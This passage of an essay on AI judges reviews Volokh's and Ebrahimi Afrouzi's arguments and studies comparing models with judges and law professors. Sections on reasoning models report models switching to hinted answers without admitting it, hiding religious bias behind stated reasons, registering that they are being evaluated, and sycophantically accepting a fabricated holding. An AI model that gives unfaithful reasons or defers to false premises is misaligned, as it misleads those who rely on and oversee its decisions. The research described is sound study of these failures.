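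Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Ebrahimi Afrouzi defends it by claiming that AI systems only predict what people would regard as correct and never really decide anything. He gives the example of a program that removes hate speech from a social media site. Researchers found that such programs agree with human moderators more often when they learn from people's judgments about whether a post broke the rule than when they learn from judgments about whether it had the features that the rule bans. In his view, the better data improved the program's predictions, but it was still only predicting, and he expects the same of every future advance.

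### Volokh's reply, and how human judges explain themselves

Volokh considered a version of this objection in 2019, under the heading of sincerity. He requires only that an AI judge give reasons that support its result, partly because the true explanation of how it got there might be a long series of mathematical operations that would mean nothing to anyone. He thinks people are in much the same position. When a judge disbelieves a witness, "the real neural nets in our brains" produce the reaction, and the judge then looks for an explanation that will persuade others.

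Volokh does want one kind of sincerity. He would condemn a judge who picked a result because it was the most likely to persuade voters before an election. He doesn't expect an AI judge to do this, because it has no career to protect, although he accepts that it also has no real views to be sincere about. But his own selection rule has the program pick the result that retired judges are most likely to accept. A truthful account of its ruling for Ms Dunn would be that it estimated 70% of them would approve, which is uncomfortably close to the reason he condemns in the human judge. Retired judges know far more law than voters do, so the rulings would be better, but they would still be based on a prediction of what the audience will accept. The objection therefore fits Volokh's program well. It fits his rule-based Judge Hal much less well, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits his argument to systems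 that work from correlations in data.

There is good evidence that human judges rationalize too. *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* (2025) quotes an interview in which Richard Posner, a retired federal appeals judge, said he looked for the sensible resolution of a case and then checked whether a Supreme Court precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in its way. He said such precedents are "often extremely easy to get around".

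In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. They varied whether a weak precedent favored one side and which of two defendants, with different but legally irrelevant characteristics, had brought the case. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges affirmed the decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. The study tested only 32 judges, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

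Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human reasons are also a sham, that is a problem for courts and no argument for machines. He also thinks the comparison with brains confuses two levels, because conscious reasoning follows precedents even though nerve cells don't. He says that most philosophers deny that reasoning can be reduced to the activity of cells. A defender of AI can use the same distinction to argue that "correlation" describes how training determined the numbers inside a model, and that the model might still apply rules at some higher level of description. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects this because he thinks an algorithm does reduce to the circuits that run it. That substantial claim about minds and machines is hard to reconcile with his statement elsewhere that he assumes nothing about how brains work.

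The experiment with federal judges creates another difficulty for Afrouzi. Sympathy for a defendant is at least an answer to the question of how a court ought to treat that person, so judges moved by sympathy would meet his standard even though their opinions would not have disclosed it. Juries give no reasons, and he concedes that he may have to limit his argument to trials without juries. Cox (2026) adds that human judges sometimes don't know what they ought to do, and uses this to question the argument that only humans can give the explanations a court requires.

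### Models that reason at length before they answer

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's article appeared in November 2024, when reasoning models were new. These models write long working notes, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each part of the notes becomes input for the text that follows. Suppose the notes in the brooch case state that an owner has six years to sue, and the ruling depends on that sentence. A rule would then be part of the basis of the decision, which is all the first premise requires.

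Someone could test this by changing "six" to "twelve" in the notes and seeing whether Ms Reed now wins. Researchers have run experiments of this kind on Claude models, cutting the notes short or inserting mistakes. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the effect on the final answers varied widely from task to task. Developers also train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to problems with known answers, so these models learn to do more than predict what a person would have said.

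Ebrahimi Afrouzi could respond that every word of the notes is a prediction. He writes that an AI's rationale comes down to correlations "however many times we pass the ball". This response is consistent, but it makes the second premise impossible to test, because it would apply equally to a program that followed the rules in every experiment anyone could devise. It is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the stated reasons produced the decision. Reasons that did are faithful, and experiments can identify at least some that are not.

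### Changing an influence and reading the reasons

Young asked 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, and another AI system judged whether the model's notes acknowledged the hint. The five kinds of hint that used added text produced 10,276 switches.

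| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Notes that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

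The notes acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. These figures depend heavily on the method. A different grading procedure put the overall rate at 82.6%, and DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 74.8% here but 39% in an earlier study with less explicit hints.

A court would normally publish only the final text, and the models mentioned the hint much less often there. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the notes mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its notes and none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which may use some of the same data, sorted 10,506 switched answers and found that 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the notes and 11.8% mentioned it in neither place. Publishing the notes with each ruling would therefore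 expose many of these influences, but not all.

Notes that leave out a hint can still be partly true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning, with the effect building up over many sentences. An opinion could then give the actual steps that led to the result, even though the professor's name affected which considerations came up.

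Quiz questions with planted hints also differ greatly from court cases. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on decisions closer to those of a judge: whether to interview a job candidate, approve a loan or admit a student. They made two versions of each application that were meant to differ in one respect, such as the applicant's sex, and recorded which decisions changed. They then checked whether the model's reasoning cited that difference as a reason.

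In one test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. When the decision differed between the two versions of an application, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The effects were small, and some pairs may have differed in unintended ways because an AI system wrote the variations. Training to reason at length did not obviously help. On the loan task, a reasoning model and a similar model without that training had the same number of influences on their decisions that they rarely mentioned.

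Either loan decision would look reasonable on its own. A panel in a Henry Test would see only one of them, so it could not tell that a sentence about religion had changed the decision.

In an April 2026 lecture, Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said that AI judges write plausible legal arguments, but "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". He also noted, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that these systems learn from the "official story" of the law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. If human judges leave their real motives out of those opinions, a model trained on them learns to give formal reasons regardless of what actually produces its decisions. Posner did not claim that the models share the judges' motives, and in his own experiments the models ignored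 the sympathies that swayed human judges.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Another way to find out what led a model to its answer is to look inside it. A model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate these into English. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have captured much of the information in them.

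This can reveal things the model's output leaves out. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that on a well-known set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated that the model had registered "this is an evaluation" in 26% of cases. But the descriptions can contain false statements, and they change with the layer of the network that researchers read. Dubach therefore advises confirming a recurring theme by other means before treating it as a finding.

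Even an accurate description shows only that some information was present. A judge can know a defendant's religion without being influenced by it, and so can a model. To show that the information affected a ruling, researchers have to change the information and see whether the ruling changes. They can use internal readings to decide which influences to test, but they can't yet use them to certify that an opinion gives the complete and true reasons for a ruling.

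### Sound arguments and predictable judges

Readers can still check an argument, whoever wrote it and whatever the motive. Anyone who opens the law report can see that the brooch opinion misstates *Armory v Delamirie*. An opinion that relied correctly on the *Limitation Act* would be sound even if the syntax monster had printed it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's objection therefore gives no reason to doubt a particular argument that has passed an independent check.

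But people also read rulings to learn how the judge will decide the next case. An applicant whose refusal letter cites too much debt will pay some of it off, which may be wasted effort if something else tipped the decision. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build their definition on this use: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They had other AI models guess how each of 18 models would answer a slightly altered question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

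gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If observers guess right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contained some real information about how the model decides. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong.

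The gain was lowest, at 6%, on moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, which are probably the closest of the tasks to a hard case in law. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car run into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men, so the principle hadn't decided the first case. A philosopher checking the first answer might still have found nothing wrong with it, because the principle is respectable.

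In a hard case, opinions for both sides may pass every check of their premises and steps, and the outcome can then depend on an influence that appears in neither opinion. Here Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right that a defensible argument is not enough for the losing party. A court can test a program for such influences by running the case again with the parties' sex or religion changed and seeing whether the ruling stays the same. This is an advantage over a human judge, who would remember the first version of the case. However, the method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test.

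## Law professors and lawyers who rated AI answers

In August 2025, sixteen American law professors took part in a real contest much like the Henry Test, for which Volokh had imagined a panel of retired judges. They read pairs of legal answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about three times in four. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) reports the result and several attempts to explain it.

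### Forty questions and 2,918 choices

All sixteen professors taught first-year contract law from the same casebook. Each wrote eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers picked forty. Ten were about what a case or statute provides, ten about what a legal doctrine means, ten about how the law applies to invented facts, and ten about why the law is the way it is. One was whether a counteroffer ends the original offer. In another, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swim to Alcatraz, then shouts "I REVOKE!" through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there.

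Each professor answered ten questions that colleagues had written. The researchers allowed about three minutes per answer and discouraged research, as if a line of students were waiting. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which runs largely on the same model but could consult the casebook, each answered all forty questions. The researchers told both systems to write like a contracts professor and to aim for 90 words, the average length of the professors' sample answers.

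A website then showed the professors a question with two unsigned answers side by side, in random order. Some pairs compared a professor's answer with an AI system's, and others compared answers from the two AI systems. No professor rated their own answer. The professors had to pick the answer they would rather give a student, even if the two seemed equally good. They could also mark either or both answers as harmful to learning. A choice took about 45 seconds in trial runs, and the professors made 2,918 choices.

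Raters chose Gemini's answer over a professor's in 75.92% of comparisons and NotebookLM's in 74.75%, an average of 75.33%. Every rater chose AI answers more often than human ones, though one did so only 56% of the time. The raters marked 3.53% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.06% of the professors' answers. Individual professors won between under 3% and 51.15% of their comparisons with the two systems, and the share of their answers marked harmful ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

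Volokh's standard is the average human performer, and the AI systems easily exceeded it. The conditions helped the AI systems, because a professor with an hour and a law library would presumably write a better answer than one with three minutes. That hardly matters for tutoring, where students get the three-minute answer, but it matters more for courts, where judges can take weeks over an opinion.

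### Agreement among the raters

The researchers wanted to know whether the professors shared a standard of quality or merely a liking for AI prose. They took pairs of answers, one from Gemini and one from a professor, that at least two raters had seen, and counted how often the raters made the same choice. The raters agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrines and invented facts.

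Some agreement is unavoidable when everyone tends to choose the AI, so Salinas and colleagues compared these figures with the lowest agreement arithmetically possible. If a share p of the raters chooses the AI, that minimum is |1 − 2p|, or 52% when p is 76%. Observed agreement was well above the minimum, which they take as evidence of a shared professional standard.

But the minimum is too easy to beat. Two raters who each choose the AI 76% of the time, and whose choices are otherwise unrelated, will agree in

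0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 64%

of cases. The 65% on doctrines and invented facts is barely higher. The comparison is rough because the AI's share of the votes varied from pair to pair, but only the policy questions show agreement that is clearly above this level. Those questions have the least definite answers, so the professors may well share a sense of what a good policy argument looks like.

Another result in the study is better evidence that the raters shared a standard. They were more likely to choose a professor's answer over the AI's when other raters also thought highly of that professor's answer. Professors whose own answers did well were no better than the rest at picking out these well-regarded answers. With only sixteen raters, the study could easily have missed a modest difference, but it found no sign of an expert minority who saw flaws in answers that the others liked.

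Asking lawyers to choose between two answers also seems to be a good way to collect their opinions. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which practicing attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. Their choices between paired answers recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their marks against a list of criteria barely did. However, the better answers were better in every respect. A harder test would be to compare a polished answer that has one serious mistake with a clumsy answer that has none.

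### How much length and style explained

To find out whether raters preferred the AI's answers because of their style, the researchers measured seven surface features of each answer: length, organization, ease of reading, confidence of tone, references to legal authority, signs of nuance, and teaching devices such as questions to the student. They fitted a model that predicted the raters' choices from how the two answers differed in these features.

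Length had the largest effect. If two answers were otherwise equally likely to win, being one standard deviation longer (a typical difference between answers) raised an answer's chance to about 65%. Answers that were easier to read or used more teaching devices tended to win less often, which is a little surprising because the answers were meant for beginners. The other four features had no clear effect.

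The AI still won more often than predicted from these features, and the gap was widest for the answers predicted to do worst. That counts against the idea that the professors simply rewarded length and polish. Salinas and colleagues think the remainder plausibly reflects better content, but it could also reflect aspects of style that the seven measures don't capture. Content can also win votes without being correct, for example when an answer confidently misstates a case.

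### Using another AI as a rater

Professors' time is expensive, so the researchers tested whether an AI could stand in for them. They gave Meta's Llama-4 Maverick model the same pairs of answers. For each professor, they set aside that professor's votes and found which answer most of the other raters had preferred. Llama matched these majorities as often as the most typical professor did.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who always chose the AI would also have matched the majority on most pairs that included a human answer. The researchers still used Llama to judge 42,652 further comparisons, including some with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, and every AI system beat the professors' average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

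AI raters have known weaknesses, including a preference for long answers and for answers from models in their own family. Karp and colleagues got a much worse result in the Polish examination, where GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis but still awarded between 85 and 90 points to three judgments that the human committee had failed. Choosing the better of two short answers is probably easier than finding what is wrong with a whole judgment. But an AI that researchers select because it agrees with professors will tend to repeat the professors' mistakes, and using it for 40,000 more comparisons does not correct them.

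### From a short answer to a judgment

The study gives good support to the limited claim that AI answers to short questions about contract law meet the standard law professors apply to each other. The panel was small and somewhat elite. Sixteen of the sixty professors invited took part, and 38% taught at the country's top fourteen law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited. But the preference appeared across all raters and all types of question, so a different panel would probably have found something similar.

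The professors' preference for an answer does not establish that it was right. Sarath Sanga, a Yale law professor and co-author, told Irish Legal News, in *Invitation to cheat*, that most fields where people test AI have a right answer, and "In law, there often isn't." But the professors labeled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer and only ten as unclear because the legal standard was vague or the authorities were missing or in conflict.

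The researchers could have had lawyers check the answers to the 24 clear questions against the cases and statutes. Comparing the results with the votes already collected would have shown how often raters preferred a wrong answer to a right one. The Henry Test lacks a similar figure for how often readers accept unsound work. The comparison would also have shown whether the AI's advantage came from making fewer mistakes or less noticeable ones.

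The harm flags don't fill this gap, because they also depend on what the raters noticed. A rater who spends 45 seconds on two answers is mostly working from memory. If all sixteen professors remembered a case slightly wrong, perhaps because they had taught it from the same book for years, an answer with the same mistake would look correct to all of them. The forced choice wouldn't expose the mistake either, since raters have to pick a winner even when both answers are wrong.

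The low error rates on short answers also don't carry over to long opinions. Suppose a 4,500-word opinion consisted of fifty 90-word passages, each with the AI's 3.53% chance of containing something harmful. If the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one in the opinion would be 1 − 0.9647⁵⁰, or about 83%. The same calculation gives 99.8% for the professors, which is implausibly high for careful legal writing. People research and revise long documents, and AI systems can too. The short-answer rates are therefore weak evidence for or against the reliability of opinions, which would have to be tested directly.

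The questions also left out some of what courts do. They stated the facts in a few lines, so nobody had to decide which of two witnesses was lying. The raters heard no reply from an opponent and imposed no loss on anyone. Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, adds that a model might reproduce the profession's middle view very well, which is useful for explaining a rule but less useful where the law develops through disagreement. A court that always followed the middle view would seldom be the first to notice that the view was mistaken.

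### One lawyer's trials with Supreme Court cases

Adam Unikowsky, who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, tested AI on much longer and harder legal work. In June 2024 he gave Claude 3 Opus the briefs from the 37 cases the Court had decided so far that term and asked it to decide them. Its decisions matched the Court's in 27 cases. In the other ten, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024), he was frequently "more persuaded by Claude's analysis than the Supreme Court's". He concluded that Claude was already capable of serving as a justice.

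An agreement rate of 73% is respectable but not remarkable. The best players in a fantasy league for predicting the Court's decisions got up to 85% right, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026). Unikowsky had asked Claude to decide the cases, not predict them, so disagreeing with the Court wasn't necessarily a failure. But this made the trial hard to fail, because he counted matches with the Court as correct and found every departure from it reasonable. Only a mistake that he noticed himself could have counted against Claude.

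He also knew which analysis was Claude's, and he is not a neutral reader. In Bloomberg Law's *Can AI Argue a Supreme Court Case Better Than a Human Lawyer?*, he calls AI "printing press part two". His opinion still deserves some weight because he knows this kind of work well, and because the Supreme Court mostly hears hard cases, where a reasonable decision may be the most anyone can ask for.

Justice Elena Kagan's reaction is harder to discount. In another of his trials, Unikowsky asked Claude to analyze the Court's divided opinions on the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Kagan called the result "exceptional". Bloomberg Law's *Kagan Says She Was Impressed by AI Bot Claude's Legal Analysis* notes that she had written both majority and dissenting opinions on the subject. She knew these opinions better than most readers of a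 judgment know its sources, so she was unusually likely to notice if Claude had misdescribed them.

In *Automating oral argument* (2025), Unikowsky describes giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a Supreme Court case he had argued himself. He had it answer the questions the justices had asked him, then combined the recording of their questions with its answers, read by a synthetic voice. Claude misunderstood a few questions, but it was fluent and responsive and made several arguments that hadn't occurred to him. He judged it an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

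The setup made the test somewhat easier for Claude. Unikowsky left out a couple of questions that no longer made sense after Claude's answers. The justices had also been reacting to him, so none of them could follow up on a weak point in what Claude said. A live panel would have followed up, which is one of the main ways judges find out whether an argument holds.

Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition and has nothing to do with the case, strengthened his side's argument. Claude wrote three fluent paragraphs about state power, constitutional text and the competence of institutions, but only after he insisted. He thought the answer was clearly better than a human lawyer could give on the spot. He offers it as proof of Claude's intellectual ability, and it is impressive. But it also supports Re's point that a good argument is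 weaker evidence when a program can write one for anything.

### A false holding in the question

Unikowsky accepts that AI invents cases but thinks this matters less at oral argument, because the model is given the briefs and precedents and doesn't need other sources. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) show another way false law can enter an argument. They repeated Unikowsky's experiment with newer models and *TikTok v. Garland*, a challenge to the US law that required TikTok's sale or ban.

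Many of the answers were again impressive. When a judge asked the government's lawyer to distinguish a precedent on Americans' right to receive foreign speech, the lawyer reached his best arguments only after repeated pressing. The model made those arguments in its first reply. But when a question attributed a fabricated holding to a leading case on how far courts should defer to the government on national security, the model accepted it and reasoned from there. Ho and Martin call this sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to go along with their users.

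The steps of such an answer can be sound, but its premise about what an earlier court decided is wrong, as in the brooch opinion. Each side in a lawsuit has an incentive to describe the precedents in its own favor, so a judge who accepts descriptions too readily will reward the side that distorts the precedents most. The model's excellent answer on foreign speech did not reveal this weakness. The professors' contest was unlikely to reveal it either, because only two of its forty questions rested on a false premise.

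### The comments that the agent may have missed

A reader who opens every cited source can still miss another kind of error. Ho and Martin asked Claude Fable 5 to study the White House Council on Environmental Quality's withdrawal of its regulations on environmental reviews, which had drawn 88,800 public comments. The model worked as an agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as web search. It had to find out whether commenters had objected that the council lacked legal authority or that people had relied on the old rules, and whether the council had answered those objections adequately. An agency that ignores a significant objection can lose in court.

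In 18 minutes, the agent found the comments, planned its searches, worked through more than 500,000 words, and wrote a structured memorandum with quotations and precise citations that a reader could check. Ho and Martin found the memorandum a strikingly useful starting point.

They then looked at the record of the agent's work and found that each search had retrieved only the top ten results, apparently to save money. Even a hundred searches with no overlap would have returned at most 1,000 comments, just over 1% of the total. That might be enough to find the common objections, particularly if many people had sent similar letters, but it is a poor way to find an unusual one. Ho and Martin imagine an agent that searches for "law professors" but not for "Sierra Club", and so misses an issue that only the Sierra Club, an environmental group, raised.

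If the memorandum reports that a certain commenter questioned the council's authority, a judge can open the comment and confirm it. The limit matters much more if the judge concludes from the memorandum that nobody raised a particular objection, or that the council answered all the important objections, because those conclusions depend on comments the agent never retrieved. The judge could then wrongly uphold the council's decision even if every quotation and citation were accurate.

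A check of the text alone would therefore pass this memorandum, even with a better reader, because the evidence about the search isn't in the text. When a conclusion depends on a complete search, the verification standard has to cover the search too. Someone could read the log, as Ho and Martin did, or repeat the searches with a higher limit to see whether new objections appear. A court could also add a few invented comments with unusual objections to a copy of the collection and count how many the agent finds.

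Ho and Martin also describe how a Stanford system called STARA repeated a survey by Justice Stephen Breyer in under an hour. Breyer's 2010 dissent included a 43-page appendix listing federal officials whom the president could remove only for good cause. STARA found 93% of the officials on Breyer's list and at least eight others who plausibly belonged there, including the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose protection the Supreme Court struck down about a decade later. Breyer's appendix had looked thorough too, and readers could not have discovered that the director was missing by checking the entries it contained.

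## AI judges tested on cases with a known legal answer

In the contract-law contest, nobody checked the answers against the law before counting the professors' votes. Two experiments by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, provide part of that check. They gave AI models cases that other researchers had already put to federal judges and recorded which way each model decided, so the result did not depend on whether any reader liked the opinion.

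### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

In the first experiment, Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to federal judges, 31 of them by Posner and Saran's count. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, the model received the facts, the legal briefs, the relevant law and a summary of earlier decisions, then had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

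As with the judges, both the precedent and the defendant varied, which gives four versions in a 2 × 2 design. The letters in this table stand for how often judges affirm in each version.

| | Decision consistent with precedent | Decision at odds with precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic defendant | a | b |
| Unsympathetic defendant | c | d |

The design separates the two influences by averaging over the other one:

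effect of precedent = (a + c)/2 − (b + d)/2

effect of sympathy = (a + b)/2 − (c + d)/2

A judge who cared only about precedent would always affirm in the left column and never in the right, so the first effect would be 100 percentage points and the second would be zero. The first effect would be zero for a judge who cared only about the defendant.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the federal judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

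Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as following the law more accurately than the judges. But the precedent was weak, so a judge who gave it little weight had not necessarily made a mistake. The experiment is better evidence of what influenced the decisions than of which decisions were right.

Posner sees the resemblance to students as a drawback. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School. Most people would not, mainly because students lack experience, but that doesn't show that the students decided this case worse than the judges did.

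The finding about sympathy may not extend to other cases either. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that models showed less of the halo effect than people did, meaning that one good quality did less to improve their overall impression of a person. The models showed more of the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. An AI judge could therefore ignore a defendant's charm and still favor an injured plaintiff.

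### A car accident under a rule and a standard

The second experiment comes closer to having a known correct answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2024) had 61 federal judges decide a claim arising from an invented car accident. The judges had 50 minutes to choose which state's law governed the claim, and their choice could determine whether damages were capped. Posner and Saran gave the same problem to GPT-5 for their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*.

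The case placed the court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule that the court applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a standard, under which the court weighs each state's connections to the dispute and applies the law of the one with the "most significant relationship" to it. Lawyers generally expect rules, such as a speed limit, to leave judges less freedom than standards, such as a duty to drive carefully.

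The accident happened in Kansas and both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way around.

| Court | Accident | Both parties' home | Correct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Each row came in two versions, one with a more sympathetic plaintiff and one with a more sympathetic defendant, for eight versions in all.

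Klerman and Spamann set the correct answers when they designed the case, years before GPT-5 existed, and Posner and Saran used the same answers. The Wyoming answers follow directly from the rule. The South Dakota answers are less certain because they depend on Klerman and Spamann's reasonable interpretation of a standard that requires judgment. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique* explains that they assumed the law of the parties' shared home state applies under that standard.

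GPT-5 chose the correct law in every run of every version, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Computertrends also gives the scores of six other models, all released in 2025.

| Who decided | Chose the correct law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

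Llama 4 Maverick, which rated contract answers in place of the law professors, chose the wrong law a quarter of the time.

A score near 50% could come from guessing or from any of several consistent habits, and the overall score alone cannot show which. A judge who always applied the law of the accident state would be right every time in Wyoming and wrong every time in South Dakota. A judge who always chose whichever state allowed full compensation would also be right in half the versions.

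Klerman and Spamann's judges do seem to have had habits of this kind. They followed the law about 77% of the time in Wyoming and less than half the time in South Dakota. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary of the study posted by Lutzi (2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply the South Dakota standard tended to apply the accident-state rule instead. They took the gap between the two states as fairly good evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do, though Posner and Saran report that the gap was not statistically significant. Even a clear gap would have two possible explanations, because the states' doctrines differ in content as well as form. Judges who liked the accident-state rule would have followed the law more often in Wyoming for that reason alone.

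GPT-5's perfect score is also limited evidence of how it would decide other cases. Running the model many times on one version shows only that its answer to that version is stable. The eight versions are variations on one question. Even if they were unrelated questions drawn at random, a model that got 31% of such questions wrong would have a 5% chance of a perfect score, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. GPT-5's training data may also have included the study, since a version of Klerman and Spamann's article had been public since 2021. That can't fully explain the score, because GPT-4.1's training data could have included it too, and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%.

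### Mistakes or justified departures

Posner and Saran argued in 2025 that the human judges' apparent weakness is really a strength, because people can depart from a rule when following it would give a morally or socially bad result. They don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. The Washington Post, in a passage reproduced in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, wrote that the first experiment highlighted either judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom".

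The car-accident case offers some evidence that the judges' decisions reflected wisdom. More judges than Klerman and Spamann expected awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap. A cap can leave a badly injured person with a fraction of what the injury cost, and a judge might reasonably think that unjust. The judges also leaned somewhat toward the plaintiff under both the rule and the standard.

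Other results fit this explanation less well. The judges' decisions did not detectably depend on which party was more sympathetic. A judge bending the law to do justice between the parties would presumably have cared about that, though a judge who thought all caps unjust might not have. The South Dakota judges' tendency to apply an older rule looks more like habit than a considered use of discretion. Posner himself said in his lecture that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors.

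The 52% probably includes both mistakes and deliberate departures from the law. A better experiment would ask each judge which state's law applied before they decided the case. Judges who named the right state but applied the other state's law would have departed deliberately, and those who named the wrong state would have made a mistake.

A deliberate departure can still be wrong. The South Dakota standard gives judges some discretion, so a judge who weighs the connections and chooses the accident state has arguably followed it. Wyoming's rule gives judges no discretion, but a judge who thinks it unjust can apply it and criticize it, or openly argue for an exception, and an appeal court can then consider the argument. If the judge instead misstates the rule to reach the better result, the opinion has the same kind of flaw as the brooch opinion, and a later court may rely on it.

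Models seem to be poor at balancing legal rules against fairness. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, that set a legal rule against the fair result in a particular case. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The models largely ignored justice when instructed to follow the law and disregarded the rules when instructed to decide by justice, while the people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than the people.

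The instruction therefore determines much of the outcome before the model receives a case. A court that adopted such a system would choose between strict law and open-ended fairness for every litigant at once, whereas human judges now make that choice case by case. Posner and Saran suspect that strictness is hard to remove because models learn from idealized accounts of judging and developers appear to have trained them to respect the rule of law.

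### How the two standards rank the same decisions

Under the verification standard, with Klerman and Spamann's key, GPT-5 clearly did better than the judges. Under the persuasion standard, it might not have.

In a hypothetical case before a court in South Dakota, the correct law caps the victim's damages at a quarter of her losses, while the other state's law would allow her full compensation. One opinion applies the cap. The other stresses where the accident happened, finds that the state where it occurred has the most significant relationship, and awards full compensation. A panel of retired judges reads both opinions. If they lean the way the judges in the experiment did, fewer than half would have chosen the correct law on their own, and many would welcome a respectable reason to compensate the victim in full.

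Under Volokh's selection rule, a program issues whichever opinion the panel is more likely to accept. With a panel like this, it could well issue the second. A program that always applied the correct law, as GPT-5 did, would lose the contest in this case for doing so.

Nobody has run such a contest, and its result is uncertain. The judges in the experiment had no finished opinion to read. A clear explanation of the South Dakota standard might have corrected those who had misremembered it, but it would probably have done less to change the minds of judges who knew the law and disliked the cap. Persuasion and accuracy are therefore likely to diverge most where the law gives a harsh result and there is a plausible argument for avoiding it.

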